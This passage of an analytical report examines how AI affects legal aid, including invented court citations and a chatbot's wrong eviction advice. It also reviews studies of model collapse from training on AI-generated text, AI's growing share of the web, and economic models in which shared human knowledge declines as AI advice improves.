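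This could delay other people's cases, including those of legal aid clients. Courts cannot hire more judges on their own, because only Congress can create permanent federal judgeships. But Shah and Levy have so far found no general slowdown. The share of self-represented cases that ended within 180 days was about the same as before the pandemic, and cases with lawyers showed a similar pattern. Judges and staff may be handling the extra work for now.

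Invented citations add to that work. In the best-known early case, *Mata v. Avianca*, a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 in June 2023 for relying on court decisions that ChatGPT had made up. The researcher Damien Charlotin's public list of rulings about such material had several hundred entries by late 2025, many involving people without lawyers.

The problem has also affected a charity that provides free legal help. In *Ayinde v Haringey* (2025), a London law centre represented a homeless man seeking housing from the local council. His barrister cited five cases that did not exist. The High Court ordered the barrister and the law centre to pay the council £2,000 each. The barrister denied using AI to write the document.

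Checking citations takes time even when they are genuine. In Cohen-Sasson's study, the typical flagged free-form complaint had 6.0 citations per 1,000 words, compared with 4.4 in the others. At those rates, a 5,000-word complaint would have about 30 citations instead of 22. Cohen-Sasson did not report how many of the citations were invented.

### How good AI legal advice is

AI models do well on legal exams. Shah and Levy cite research in which GPT-4, released in March 2023, scored above the pass mark for the American bar exam in every jurisdiction and averaged 83% on tasks that involved identifying the legal issue. Today's models are much better. But exam questions supply the relevant facts, whereas a tenant may not know that the date on an eviction notice matters and may never mention it to a chatbot.

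Tests on the problems poor people bring to legal aid are more useful, because the rules are often local and the deadlines short. In March 2024, the news site The Markup tested an official New York City chatbot for business owners. The chatbot wrongly said that landlords could refuse tenants with housing vouchers and could lock tenants out. A landlord who acted on this advice could have illegally made someone homeless. The test does not show how often current chatbots make such mistakes.

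If a tenant relies on wrong advice from AI and misses a deadline, a legal aid lawyer may first have to ask the court to reopen the case. That would take time away from other clients, much as reports of nonexistent flaws took time from curl's maintainers. There seems to be no published count of how often this happens. But AI could also save lawyers time by prompting people to seek help earlier or to arrive with their documents in order.

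### Legal aid staff use AI too

Legal aid offices have begun using AI to help more people with the staff they have. Stanford students worked with the San Bernardino office on an AI interviewer that asks applicants about their housing problem, applies the office's rules on whom it can help and writes a summary for staff (Stanford Law School). The students also built a tool that drafts letters for tenants with disabilities, such as requests for a landlord to allow a service animal. Lone Star Legal Aid in Texas has built three chatbots, including tools for its lawyers and for the public (Legal Services Corporation, *A Texas legal services organization built three AI chatbots*).

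In an early field study, the legal scholars Colleen Chien and Miriam Kim gave 91 American legal aid workers access to AI tools for up to two months. About 90% of them said the tools made them more productive, but the study did not measure whether their offices helped more clients or won more cases. A stronger test would give AI to randomly chosen offices and compare how many people they turned away with how many the other offices did.

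The practice director of England's largest legal aid firm has described AI as an increasingly vital part of how firms can afford legal aid work, according to Legal Futures' *AI playing vital role in managing legal aid work* (2026). This is one firm's account, but if it is right, AI may be preserving some human help that would otherwise have disappeared.

### People who had no lawyer, and people who cannot use AI

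For many people, the alternative to AI is no legal help at all. Poggio (2026) reports in *LSC Seeks $2.14B As White House Pushes To Slash Funding* that LSC officials argue a huge shortage of legal help keeps low-income people out of the civil justice system. A chatbot that explains a court notice correctly can help a tenant who has no lawyer, even if a lawyer would have done much more.

In a 2013 study of eviction cases in Massachusetts, James Greiner and colleagues randomly offered some tenants full representation by a lawyer, while the others got only limited help, such as guidance on filling in court forms. About two-thirds of the tenants offered full representation kept their homes, compared with about one-third of the others. A chatbot can draft and explain documents, but it cannot negotiate with a landlord at the courthouse or question a witness, so its users may do no better than the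 tenants who got limited help.

Some legal aid clients cannot use a chatbot. The director of the Pro Bono Center in Washington, D.C., says in the D.C. Bar's *Meet L.E.S.L.Y., the Pro Bono Center's Innovative AI Concierge* that a significant portion of the center's clients have no internet access. Others have a phone but cannot read well enough to follow an answer or check it against a court notice. AI can translate for some people who speak little English, but they may not notice if it mistranslates a legal term.

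These people would gain the most if others left the queue, since they might finally reach someone by phone. But they would also be hurt the most if an office moved its first interview online to save money, or if a funder cut the office's budget because everyone else seemed to be managing with AI.

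## Whether AI training data gets worse when fewer people write in public

Chatbots can answer many questions because their developers trained them on text that people had published to help each other. If those people now ask a chatbot instead, developers may have less new human writing for training the next model, and more text that earlier models wrote. The feared loop has five steps:

1. Companies train AI models on text that people have published.
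2. Users take their questions to the models instead of to forums and reference sites.
3. People publish less new text.
4. AI systems write a growing share of the text that does appear.
5. Companies train later models on that text, and those models get worse.

The start of the loop is well established. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes the public web as the largest source of text for training language models, and many users have clearly moved from Stack Overflow to AI. It is less clear that people publish less overall. Few people now ask questions on Stack Overflow, but edits to Wikipedia rose over the past decade, and Reddit gained comments after Google expanded AI Overviews. The claim that later models get worse is the most disputed.

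### Training a model on its own output

Model collapse is the loss of accuracy and variety in a model trained on the output of earlier models. The best-known demonstration is *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, published in *Nature* by Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024). They further trained OPT-125m, a small language model, on a collection of Wikipedia articles. They then had it continue each short passage of the articles, which produced an artificial collection of the same size, and trained the next version on that. They repeated this for nine generations.

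The researchers measured perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts real text less well. The version trained on the real articles scored 34. When later versions trained on none of the original articles, perplexity rose by 20 to 28 points. When each generation also received a random 10% of the articles, performance fell only slightly, although these versions also trained for twice as long. Without the original articles, the text eventually became nonsense. The ninth-generation model continued a passage about medieval church towers with a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

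When AI models are trained on text generated by earlier models, rare content disappears first. Suppose one in every 1,000 sentences in a training set mentions a certain disease, and a model that has learned this frequency perfectly generates 1,000 new sentences. The chance that none of them mentions the disease is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. If that happens, a model trained only on those sentences can't learn about the disease or include it in the text it generates for the next model. Real models also make errors because they are too simple to represent everything in the data or because training is imperfect, and these errors can build up over the generations. Shumailov and colleagues warn that the rare content is often about marginalised groups.

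### Adding AI text instead of replacing human text

Developers normally keep their old data when they train a new model. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, therefore compared two ways of using AI text. They trained a series of small language models on simple children's stories and had each model write a new set of stories. In one version the new stories replaced the old ones, and in the other the researchers added them to everything already collected.

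When the new stories replaced the old ones, each generation of models predicted the original kind of story less well. When the researchers added the new stories to the old ones instead, later models did as well as the first or better. The larger amount of data does not fully explain the difference, because models trained on replacement sets of the same size, made up purely of AI-written stories, still got worse, though more slowly.

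Gerstgrasser and colleagues also proved a similar result for a simple statistical model. If each generation's data replace the previous generation's, every generation adds the same amount of error, so ten generations produce ten times as much as one. If the data accumulate, generation *i* adds at most 1/*i*² as much error as the first, because each new batch is a smaller part of the whole. The total error is then at most about 1.55 times the first generation's after ten generations, and it never exceeds 1.65 times.

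When the researchers repeated the experiment with pictures of faces, adding the new pictures to the old ones only slowed the decline, and details such as glasses disappeared. The "original" stories in the language experiment came from earlier OpenAI models, so that experiment shows the value of keeping the starting data, whether or not people wrote it. It does not show what happens when the world changes and nobody writes about it, because the researchers tested every generation on the same kind of story.

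### Results from 2025 and 2026

Researchers often disagree about model collapse because they define it differently. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found eight definitions in 28 papers. For example, two teams disagreed about an experiment in which an image model's error doubled over five generations and then levelled off. One team called this collapse because the error had risen, while the other said it wasn't collapse because the error had stopped rising. Schaeffer and colleagues, some of whom also worked on the accumulation experiments, argue that the catastrophic predictions depend on unrealistic conditions, but they consider the loss of rare content a real threat.

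Theoretical results also differ with the assumptions. *Context Collapse* (2026) cites a proof that as little as 0.1% AI text can stop a model from improving as its training set grows. *Learning with Synthetic Data via SGD in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (2026) explains that some extra error then remains no matter how much data the developer adds. This is compatible with the accumulation result, since an error can stay small without reaching zero. But *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proves that models can avoid collapse even as the human share of the data shrinks towards zero, if each generation has enough data and the model meets some standard conditions.

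Tests on larger models suggest that the type of AI text matters. In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) trained more than 1,000 language models on different mixtures of web pages and AI text. With a large training set, models trained on one-third AI-rewritten web pages and two-thirds ordinary web pages reached the same accuracy five to ten times faster than models trained on ordinary pages alone. Textbooks that an AI had written from scratch did worse than the rewritten pages. Models trained on two-thirds textbooks performed worse than those trained only on ordinary pages, though models trained on one-third textbooks eventually performed better.

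Rewritten pages probably work well because they keep the facts that people put in the originals. But the researchers trained each model on AI text only once, so they did not test whether errors build up over generations. Their largest models had only 3 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned.

Studies disagree about whether larger models can be trained on more AI-generated text without harm. Kang and colleagues found that training on a high proportion of AI text became slightly less favourable as models grew. *Characterizing Model Behavior Under Synthetic Data Training* (2025), which tested models with up to 12 billion parameters, concluded that larger models can safely use more AI text. Neither study tested models as large as today's leading ones.

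Repeated training on AI text still harms small models. In *Epidemiology of Model Collapse*, Wang (2026) ran 192 chains of training with GPT-2, a language model from 2019, and a measure of the variety of two-word combinations fell from 0.68 to 0.38. But in *SynthSentry* (2026), a study of how to detect AI text in training data, contaminated data did not make the models trained on it less accurate. Developers who keep their human text and select AI text carefully can therefore probably avoid a general collapse, but may still lose rare material.

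### How much of the web AI now writes

Visokay and colleagues estimated how much AI text a developer would find on the web. They sampled 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use for training, and ran AI detectors on them. They corrected for the detectors' mistakes, partly by checking how often the detectors flagged pages from before 2022. In August 2026, about 24% of pages contained text that AI had written or edited:

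| Type of page | Share with AI-written or AI-edited text |
|---|---|
| On the most widely linked sites | 11.6% |
| On the least linked sites | 27.5% |
| English only | 32.8% |
| No English | 17.0% |
| .com | 29.5% |
| .edu | 6.1% |
| .gov | 5.8% |

The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year from early 2023 to early 2025 and by 8.1 points a year after that. However, it includes pages that a person wrote and then improved with AI, and those pages may contain as much human knowledge as before.

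The AI share of published pages can rise without people writing less. If people kept publishing 100 pages a week while AI systems went from publishing none to publishing 32, the AI share would rise to 24%. About four-fifths of the actual growth came from sites that few others link to, such as those of small businesses and local organisations. Most of it would therefore probably have happened even if nobody had left forums or Wikipedia.

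Developers also filter web pages before training on them, but some bad pages get through. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) traced pages from Nepenthes, a program that traps crawlers in endless pages of nonsense text. Common Crawl had captured 53 of these pages in 2025. One was in FineWeb, a public training set built from Common Crawl, and the researchers estimated that FineWeb's filters let through about 3% of such pages. The language filter classified the page as English with 98.5% confidence. Fluent AI text with factual errors is probably harder to filter out than nonsense.

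### AI-written answers on Stack Exchange

Some AI text has entered the forums. Liu (2026), in *Where Language-Model Vocabulary Rose on Stack Exchange*, measured how often 56 words that language models overuse, such as "crucial" and "ensure", appeared in 3.8 million answers posted between January 2019 and March 2024. The answers came from 170 Stack Exchange sites, excluding Stack Overflow. From the second quarter of 2023, these words were about 14% more common than expected from their earlier trend. Liu repeated the calculation with 1,000 lists of ordinary words that had been about as common, and the largest rise for any list was about 7%.

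Before ChatGPT, 5.6% of answers contained at least one of these words, so a 14% rise would take that to about 6.4%. The rise does not show what share of the answers AI wrote, because an AI-written answer may contain none of the words, and people may pick them up from reading AI text.

The words became about 29% more common relative to ordinary words on the third of sites where people had edited the fewest answers before ChatGPT, but did not increase on the most edited third. Editors removing the words does not explain this difference, because the same pattern appeared among answers nobody had edited. The difference mostly followed how often people revised their own answers. People who keep their answers up to date may have less use for AI, or AI answers may be better suited to the least edited sites, many of which deal with particular products. If the words do reflect AI use, developers could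 reduce the AI text in their training data by favouring the most edited sites.

### What Stack Overflow's ban did

Stack Overflow banned answers written by ChatGPT on 5 December 2022, five days after ChatGPT's release. Moderators said the answers read well but were often wrong, and arrived faster than volunteers could check them. Liu cites a later test by Kabir and colleagues in which about half of ChatGPT's answers to Stack Overflow questions contained incorrect information. Many other sites in the network announced similar rules, but Liu had no record of which ones, so could not tell whether the rules limited AI text.

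*Unraveling the Impact* compares Stack Overflow with AskProgramming, a Reddit community, before and after Stack Overflow banned ChatGPT-generated answers. After the ban, answers on Stack Overflow became longer and more complex and received more upvotes, but people posted fewer questions and answers, and fewer people contributed for the first time. ChatGPT's release a few days before the ban could also explain the fall in posting.

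*Can Banning AI-generated Content Save User-Generated Q&A Platforms?* (Wang and Zheng, 2024) compares sites that banned AI answers with sites in the same network that did not, all of which faced ChatGPT's release. Bans reduced the number and quality of both questions and answers, and fewer questions were resolved. Wang and Zheng suggest that people partly replaced the AI answers with human answers that were even worse on average, which discouraged others from asking good questions. However, sites with the most trouble from AI may have been the most likely to ban it, which could make the bans look more harmful than they were.

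Both studies found that posting fell, but their findings on quality differ. Longer answers and more upvotes do not prove that answers became more accurate, so it is unclear whether the bans made the forums better training data.

### Wikipedias full of machine translation

The loop could do the most damage in languages with little text online. Volunteers on four African-language editions of Wikipedia estimated that 40% to 60% of their articles were uncorrected machine translations, according to MIT Technology Review's *How AI and Wikipedia have sent vulnerable languages into a doom spiral*. The magazine also checked the edition in Inuktitut, an Indigenous language of Canada, and found that more than two-thirds of the pages longer than a few sentences contained some machine-translated text.

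Wikipedia is sometimes the largest source of online text in a language with few speakers (MIT Technology Review, 2025). A translation tool trained on a faulty article may repeat its mistakes, and someone who doesn't speak the language may then use the tool to write another article. A few hundred bad pages would be a tiny share of the billions in English, but they could make up much of a model's training text in a language with few speakers.

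Eurac Research's *Greenland* describes pages on Greenlandic Wikipedia that looked plausible to outsiders but were often unreadable or wrong, because people who did not speak the language had filled the site using machine translation. Wikimedia's language committee eventually agreed to close the edition. A committee member commented in Meta-Wiki's *Closure of Greenlandic Wikipedia* that Greenlandic has roughly 60,000 speakers, but only one or two had contributed in two decades.

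Hardly any Greenlandic speakers had ever written for their Wikipedia, so they did not abandon it for chatbots. The case illustrates how machine text can fill a shared resource that has too few people to check it, but not the earlier part of the loop, in which AI draws those people away. There also seems to be no published measurement of how much the faulty articles have harmed AI models.

Machine-translated articles are not always bad. *Convergence in Science, Divergence in Religion* (2026) found that 41.5% of the Swahili articles in its sample came from Wikipedia's translation tool or appeared to involve bots, compared with 7% or less in most European languages. The researchers did not check the quality of these articles, and fluent speakers may have corrected many of them. Wikimedia has offered its own translation system since July 2023. The University of Edinburgh's *Wikipedia at 24* reports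 that the system covers more than 70 languages that other services do not. Such a tool can help speakers of a language write articles faster, but it also makes it easier for outsiders to add text that nobody can check.

The problem extends beyond Wikipedia. Native or fluent speakers checked samples in 23 languages from *HPLT 3.0* (2025), a collection of web text for training AI. The share of unnatural text, including obvious machine translation, varied widely between languages, though the checkers also differed in what they considered unnatural.

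### Why AI got better at programming anyway

The strongest version of the prediction, that losing a forum quickly makes models worse, has failed. Programming should have been one of the first subjects affected, but AI has become much better at it. Early ChatGPT often answered Stack Overflow questions wrongly, whereas AI agents now build whole programs and find real security flaws in software as widely used as curl.

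One reason is that AI developers can still train on Stack Overflow's archive of old answers, along with public code on GitHub and software documentation. They also have four substitutes for new forum posts.

For programming, the most important replacement for public writing is probably code that a computer can run. A developer can give a model a task, have it write 100 solutions, run them all and train the next model only on those that pass certain tests. The tests remove many errors before another model can learn them. The experiments in which models collapsed lacked this step. But a program can pass its tests and still be insecure or hard to maintain, and questions about law or cooking usually have no such test.

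Private conversations in which people fix bugs with AI are another substitute for public posts as training data. Shumailov and colleagues predicted that records of real people using AI would become more valuable as AI text spread. But these records don't always show whether an answer worked, because someone who stops replying may have solved the problem or given up. On a forum, other experts can correct a wrong answer.

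Companies can also pay people to write what volunteers no longer do. *SMOL* (2025), for example, provides professional translations in 115 languages with little text online. Paid experts can fill gaps the company knows about, but they are less likely to come across problems nobody has thought to ask them about.

Developers can also have AI write the training data. *It's All Training* (2026) proposes a recipe that uses only AI-written data. But an AI normally has to learn from people before it can write useful material. Kang and colleagues note that developers who trained earlier models on AI-written textbooks acknowledged that the models had weak factual grounding and were more likely to invent facts.

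AI models have improved at programming, but the loss of public questions may still have held them back. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) defines collapse as doing much worse than a model trained on the same amount of natural data. Under that definition, a model could improve every year and still count as collapsed. To measure any harm, researchers could train otherwise identical models with and without recent forum posts, then test them on problems that first appeared in the same years as the posts. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison.

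### New software, small languages and local facts

A shortage of public questions seems most likely to matter for new software. An AI agent can read the documentation and source code of a program released last week, and may be able to run it. But some faults appear only when people combine the program with a particular device or an old database. On a busy forum, the first person to solve such a problem could post the answer for everyone else. A chatbot can find the answer through web search only if someone has posted it.

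Small languages have fewer substitutes for public writing as training data. *Omnilingual MT* (2026), which presents a translation system for 1,600 languages, treats training data as one of the main obstacles to good translation for the smaller ones. A computer cannot check whether a sentence sounds natural as easily as it can check whether a program runs, and there may be few professional translators to hire.

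Similarly, if a town moves its recycling centre and nobody writes about it, an AI cannot work out the new address from older text. *MultiLoKo* (2025) tests models on local knowledge in 31 languages, and its results suggest that the testing also needs people. Every model scored lower on average on machine-translated questions than on human-translated ones, probably in part because some of the machine translations no longer made sense. The test does not show whether a decline in public writing has made models worse.

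### What the public loses when answers stay private

Even if AI companies find enough training data, the public loses the answers that stay private. If 1,000 people run into the same fault in a new program and each asks a chatbot, many may repeat the same failed attempts. The chatbot's maker can train its next model on the solution from the first few conversations, but someone who doesn't use that company's chatbot won't find it.

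Private answers are also harder to correct. On Stack Overflow, a reader who notices a security flaw in an answer can add a warning for everyone. If a chatbot gives the same flawed answer to 1,000 people, an expert who spots the flaw in one conversation cannot warn the other 999. The company may fix the problem for all of them at once, but only if it learns of the flaw.

The programmers who maintain the software lose information too. They learn from public questions which instructions confuse people and which faults are common. If users work around a fault with a chatbot's help and never report it, the maintainers may not know it exists.

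Private records also favor companies that already have many users, because a new company can train on a public archive but not on a rival's conversations. Shumailov and colleagues predicted a related "first mover advantage" for companies that had collected web pages before AI text became common. The largest AI companies could therefore have plenty of data while universities, smaller developers and people searching for an answer have less.

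## Economic models in which shared knowledge runs down

A programmer who tracks down a rare bug benefits mainly from having a working program and hardly at all from writing up the solution for strangers. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) builds an economic model on this difference in incentives. In the model, AI gives people such good advice that they learn less for themselves, and shared knowledge declines. *Generative artificial intelligence reduces social welfare through model collapse* (Baumann, Akçay and Plotkin, 2026) models a different danger, in which AI gets worse as more people use it but still saves each of them enough effort to be worth using. Both papers are theoretical and do not measure whether these effects are happening.

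### How good advice reduces learning

Acemoglu and colleagues assume that a good decision needs two kinds of knowledge. General knowledge, such as how a disease works, is useful to everyone. Context-specific knowledge, such as a patient's symptoms, concerns one case. In the simplest version of the model, a decision succeeds only if the person gets both right.

People who study their own case also add a little to general knowledge, which the next generation inherits. With some constants left out, the model comes down to three equations:

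*Y* = *Y*₀ + *e* + *A*

Payoff = *P*(*K*) × *P*(*Y*) − cost of effort

1/(next generation's *K*) = 1/(*K* + *N* × *e*) + *d*

*K* is the precision of general knowledge, and *Y* is the precision of what someone knows about their own case. *Y* is the sum of what they know at the start (*Y*₀), their effort to learn (*e*) and the accuracy of AI advice (*A*). *P* is the chance that knowledge of a given precision is close enough to the truth, which is 68% for a precision of 1 and 95% for a precision of 4. *N* is the number of people who pool what they learn, and *d* is how much the world changes between generations, which makes old knowledge less useful.

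Accurate AI advice reduces the effort people put into learning because they have less to gain from it. Suppose general knowledge is right 90% of the time and someone without AI knows their own case with a precision of 1. One more unit of effort raises their chance of a good decision from 61% to 76%. If AI has already raised the precision to 4, the same effort raises it only from 86% to 88%. The person can then sensibly make less effort and still decide better than before.

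The harm comes later, through general knowledge, which people maintain together even though each person's effect on it is too small for them to consider. Suppose *K* is 5, *d* is 0.1 and one generation's learning adds 5. The total is 10, and the next generation inherits 1/(1/10 + 0.1), which is 5 again. If people learn less because of AI and add only 2, the next generation inherits about 4.1. Effort then becomes less rewarding, because the details of a case are of little use to someone who doesn't understand the subject. People cut their effort again, and general knowledge falls further.

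### When general knowledge collapses

Whether the decline stops depends on how sharply people cut their effort when the reward for it falls. Economists measure this with an elasticity, the percentage by which effort changes when the reward changes by 1%. The critical value in the model is 4, at which a 10% fall in the reward for learning cuts effort by 34%.

The number 4 comes from the case where general knowledge is already very low. Suppose people are making just enough effort to maintain it, and it then halves. Maintaining the smaller amount takes only a quarter of the effort, but the reward for effort falls by about 29%. If the elasticity is 2, people still make half as much effort as before, which is more than enough, so knowledge recovers. If the elasticity is 6, they make only an eighth as much, and knowledge keeps falling towards zero.

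With an elasticity above 4, a community can end up with plenty of general knowledge or none, depending on whether it starts with more than a threshold amount. More accurate AI raises that threshold, and past a certain accuracy, general knowledge collapses regardless of how much the community started with. With an elasticity below 4, general knowledge doesn't collapse in this way, but it still declines as AI advice improves.

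Kallel and El Louadi (2026) point out in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, a critical appraisal published in July, that whether the collapse happens depends on how elastic effort is and how accurate AI becomes. Posts on social media presented the result as proof that AI will destroy human knowledge.

### Mentors, enthusiasts and AI discoveries

The people in the model are identical, live for one period and learn only to improve their own decisions. In *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, Robbins objects that real generations overlap and that many older people devote their effort to passing on what they know, like the grandmothers whose help in raising children some anthropologists credit with shaping human evolution. Better AI advice would not stop these people from teaching, or stop others from learning for its own sake, because neither group is working for the private benefit that AI provides.

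Even a little of this work could prevent a total collapse, though the loss would still be serious. In the example above, a healthy community added 5 to general knowledge in each generation. If everyone else stopped learning but mentors and enthusiasts kept adding 0.1, or 2% as much, *K* would settle at about 0.95 instead of zero. General knowledge would then be right 67% of the time, compared with 97% when *K* is 5.

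However, mentors have to learn their subject before they can teach it. If too few newcomers learn it, the number of mentors could shrink, as the number of regulars did on some Stack Exchange sites.

AI can also produce general knowledge itself. Kallel and El Louadi give the example of AlphaFold, an AI system whose predictions of protein structures are available to all biologists. In an extension of Acemoglu and colleagues' model, a steady flow of AI discoveries keeps general knowledge from ever falling to zero, but more accurate advice still reduces it. This result assumes that the flow of discoveries stays fixed as the advice improves. In practice, the technical advances that improve the advice may also increase the flow of discoveries, and general knowledge could then rise.

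Kallel and El Louadi add that AI can help people share what they learn, for example by turning a programmer's one-off fix into documentation. In the equations, this has the same effect as a larger *N*. Acemoglu and colleagues found that general knowledge would still dwindle as advice became more and more accurate, unless the pooling of knowledge also improved very quickly.

### Why welfare can rise and then fall

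In the model, welfare is the average payoff once general knowledge has settled at its long-run level. The following made-up values show how it can peak at a middling level of AI accuracy:

| AI advice | *K* | General knowledge right | *Y* | Own case right | Good decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 97% | 2 | 84% | 82% |
| Fairly accurate | 4 | 95% | 4 | 95% | 91% |
| Very accurate | 1 | 68% | 9 | 99.7% | 68% |

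Fairly accurate advice helps people a lot with their own case and reduces their general knowledge only a little. Very accurate advice adds less than five percentage points to the chance of getting one's own case right but lowers the chance of getting the general part right by 27 points. The table leaves out the effort people save. Including it would make the AI rows look somewhat better.

Acemoglu and colleagues proved that welfare has a single peak of this kind, provided people start with some knowledge of their own situation. The best accuracy can be zero, so that any AI advice reduces long-run welfare. *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (2026) reaches a similar result by modeling people's own skills. In that model, better AI assistance can reduce welfare by leaving more people with low skills, if effort responds strongly enough.

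### Why better pooling helps

When more people pool what they learn, the same effort informs more of them. General knowledge rises, which makes learning more rewarding, so people also put in more effort. AI advice has the opposite effect because it replaces effort. In the model, better pooling therefore always raises welfare and makes a collapse less likely.

The protection grows slowly, though. In very large communities, the AI accuracy that triggers a collapse rises only with the logarithm of the number of people, *N*. Doubling that accuracy would take roughly the square of the original *N*, for example 100 million people instead of 10,000.

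*Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026), a plain-language summary from the MIT Stone Center, which published the paper, lists public forums, professional networks, open repositories and internet search as ways of pooling knowledge. This suggests the main version of the model may understate the harm from substitution, because it keeps *N* fixed while AI advice improves. When a forum loses users, it also pools less knowledge, since the people who still learn something new have fewer others to share it with.

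Using AI to pool people's knowledge can leave them less well informed. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studies an AI system that learns from people's beliefs and feeds a summary back to them. If the system updates too quickly, no way of weighting its training data reliably improves what people learn. Replacing several specialised systems with one global system makes learning worse on at least one subject.

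In *Discussion of “AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse” and the geopolitical backdrop*, Fetzer accepts the mechanism but thinks the paper overlooks the role of markets. Companies can sell predictions about individuals, but they earn little from checking and sharing general knowledge. Fetzer therefore expects markets to make the problem worse, and wants universities, public agencies and communities to validate and share knowledge.

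### A pause and then a cap on accuracy

Acemoglu and colleagues also worked out what a regulator could do in their model if effort is elastic enough for general knowledge to collapse. The regulator would first suppress AI advice entirely, so that people had to learn for themselves and general knowledge recovered. It would then allow AI advice again but add random noise to the recommendations, permanently capping their accuracy at the level that maximises long-run welfare.

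The pause is unnecessary if general knowledge is still high enough when the cap begins. It works only if knowledge has not already fallen below the threshold that would apply without AI. The calculation counts only average welfare over an unlimited future, so it ignores what people lose during the pause, such as the worse advice a patient might get during a ten-year pause.

A regulator would also have little room for error. For very large communities, the ratio of the best accuracy to the accuracy that triggers a collapse approaches *ε*/(1 + *ε*), where *ε* is the elasticity of effort. If *ε* is 5, the best accuracy is about 83% of the accuracy that triggers a collapse, so a cap set 20% too high would reach the collapse point. The regulator would have to choose the cap without a good estimate of *ε*.

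Kallel and El Louadi consider a general cap politically infeasible. No developer has a reason to make its product worse while competitors improve theirs, and countries would struggle to agree on a definition of accuracy or verify compliance. They think rules for particular professions are more realistic and would rather strengthen the institutions that pool human knowledge, which helps whatever the elasticity turns out to be. Robbins objects to deliberately making advice worse and suggests employing senior practitioners to audit and correct what AI tells people.

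### A model in which AI gets worse with use

Baumann and colleagues model pairs of people who share the results of joint work, such as a report. Each person can do their part themselves, have AI do it, or do nothing and benefit from their partner's work. Over time, people copy whichever choice works out best for those who make it.

Two people who both do human work produce something worth *b* to each of them, with half of that value coming from each person's part. If both use AI, the result is worth *a* to each, where

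*a* = *b* − *m* × *x*

*x* is the share of people using AI, and *m* is the strength of model collapse. AI starts out as good as human work and gets worse as more people use it.

In one of the paper's examples, *b* is 4.5, human work costs 2, AI work costs 1.5 and *m* is 2. Without AI, everyone works, because each person's own work costs them 2 and returns 2.25. Their partner's work brings them another 2.25, so the average payoff is 4.5 − 2 = 2.5.

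When AI arrives, the first person to switch saves 0.5 in effort and loses nothing in quality. As others follow, *a* falls. Once half the people use AI, *a* is 3.5, so each AI-made part is worth 1.75 to each partner instead of 2.25. Switching now saves 0.5 in effort but loses 0.5 in quality, so people stop switching. A partner's part is then worth 2 on average. Someone who does human work gets 2.25 + 2 − 2 = 2.25, and someone who uses AI gets 1.75 + 2 − 1.5 = 2.25. Both get less than the 2.5 everyone had before AI.

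The effort AI users save makes up for their own loss of quality, but their partners lose another 0.5 and get nothing in return. People who still do all their own work therefore lose as much as those who switched, much like the users who depend on a shared service.

| Share using AI | Value of AI work (*a*) | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4.50 | 2.50 |
| 12.5% | 4.25 | 2.53 |
| 25% | 4.00 | 2.50 |
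| 50% | 3.50 | 2.25 |

With these numbers, the average payoff is highest when one person in eight uses AI, and it falls below its level without AI once more than a quarter do. People keep switching to AI past both points because they consider only their own payoff.

Baumann and colleagues proved that this loss does not depend on the straight-line formula for *a*. If people would do a task without AI, and the long-run outcome is a stable mix of human and AI work, average welfare is always lower than it was before AI. They conclude that such a mix is a sign of harm, even if people and AI appear to complement each other. This conclusion relies on everyone having the same costs and skills. Real people may also mix human and AI work because each is better at different parts of a job.

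### Tasks that nobody would do without AI

If *b* is only 3.5 and everything else stays the same, AI instead makes everyone better off. A person's own work then brings them 1.75 but costs 2, so nobody does it, and without AI the average payoff is zero. AI work costs 1.5, which makes it worth doing until a quarter of the people use AI and its value to each partner has fallen to 1.5. The other three-quarters do nothing and benefit from their partners' AI work, and the average payoff is 0.375.

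Baumann and colleagues give examples such as transcribing meetings and documenting code. They call some of these tasks "busy-work" and contrast them with "poetry", their name for work that people would do anyway and that AI could spoil by learning from its own output.

Habits can connect the two kinds of task. In another example, people divide their time between busy-work and poetry but must use the same method for both. When they spend all their time on poetry, AI reduces average welfare by 0.12. When busy-work takes up 56% of their time, the loss reaches 0.75, because people who rely on AI for busy-work also use it for poetry. Once busy-work takes up more than 62.5%, AI raises welfare by 0.8, because without it people would stop working altogether. Forcing everyone to use one method is an extreme assumption, but some harmful spillover also occurs when people can switch methods for a small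 penalty.

### Whether wider use really makes AI worse

Baumann and colleagues assume that AI work is never better than human work and gets worse as more people use AI, but the decline matters more for their result. An AI that started out better than human work would still lead to the harmful mix if wide use reduced its value to 3.5. If its value stayed above 4 even with universal use, everyone would use it and be better off than before. In the example where *b* is 4.5, AI therefore reduces welfare only if universal use lowers its value by more than 0.5, or about 11%.

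That limit depends on the cost of using AI, which the example sets at three-quarters of the cost of human work. The cost is much lower for someone who gets an answer within seconds. At a cost of 0.2 instead of 1.5, AI would reduce welfare only if universal use lowered its quality by more than 1.8, or 40%. Koren and colleagues' model of open-source software is similarly sensitive to how much effort AI saves.

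So far, AI has improved while its use has grown enormously, and developers can usually avoid a general collapse. A company whose new model turned out worse could also keep offering the old one, which would prevent quality from falling, at least for subjects that change slowly.

When a subject changes quickly, an old AI model becomes less useful even if it never gets worse at reproducing what it learned. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (Le, 2026) includes this kind of ageing in a related economic model. People can find out a fact themselves at a cost of 0.3, or ask AI almost for free and risk a wrong answer. A correct answer is worth 1, so finding out for oneself always yields 0.7. While AI is right more than 70% of the time, more people ask it and fewer discover anything new for it to learn from, so its accuracy falls to 70%. The average payoff rises at first and then returns to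 0.7, its level before AI.

Two changes to the assumptions make the outcome much better. If people can check an AI answer at a cost of 0.05 and look for the right one when it is wrong, the average payoff settles at about 0.93. If the cost of finding out varies between people from 0 to 0.6, the average payoff is 0.84 even without checking. Most of the gain goes to those who would have found it hardest to learn the fact themselves, and those who still do their own research lose nothing. Le has not tested any of this with real users.

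### What data could settle the question

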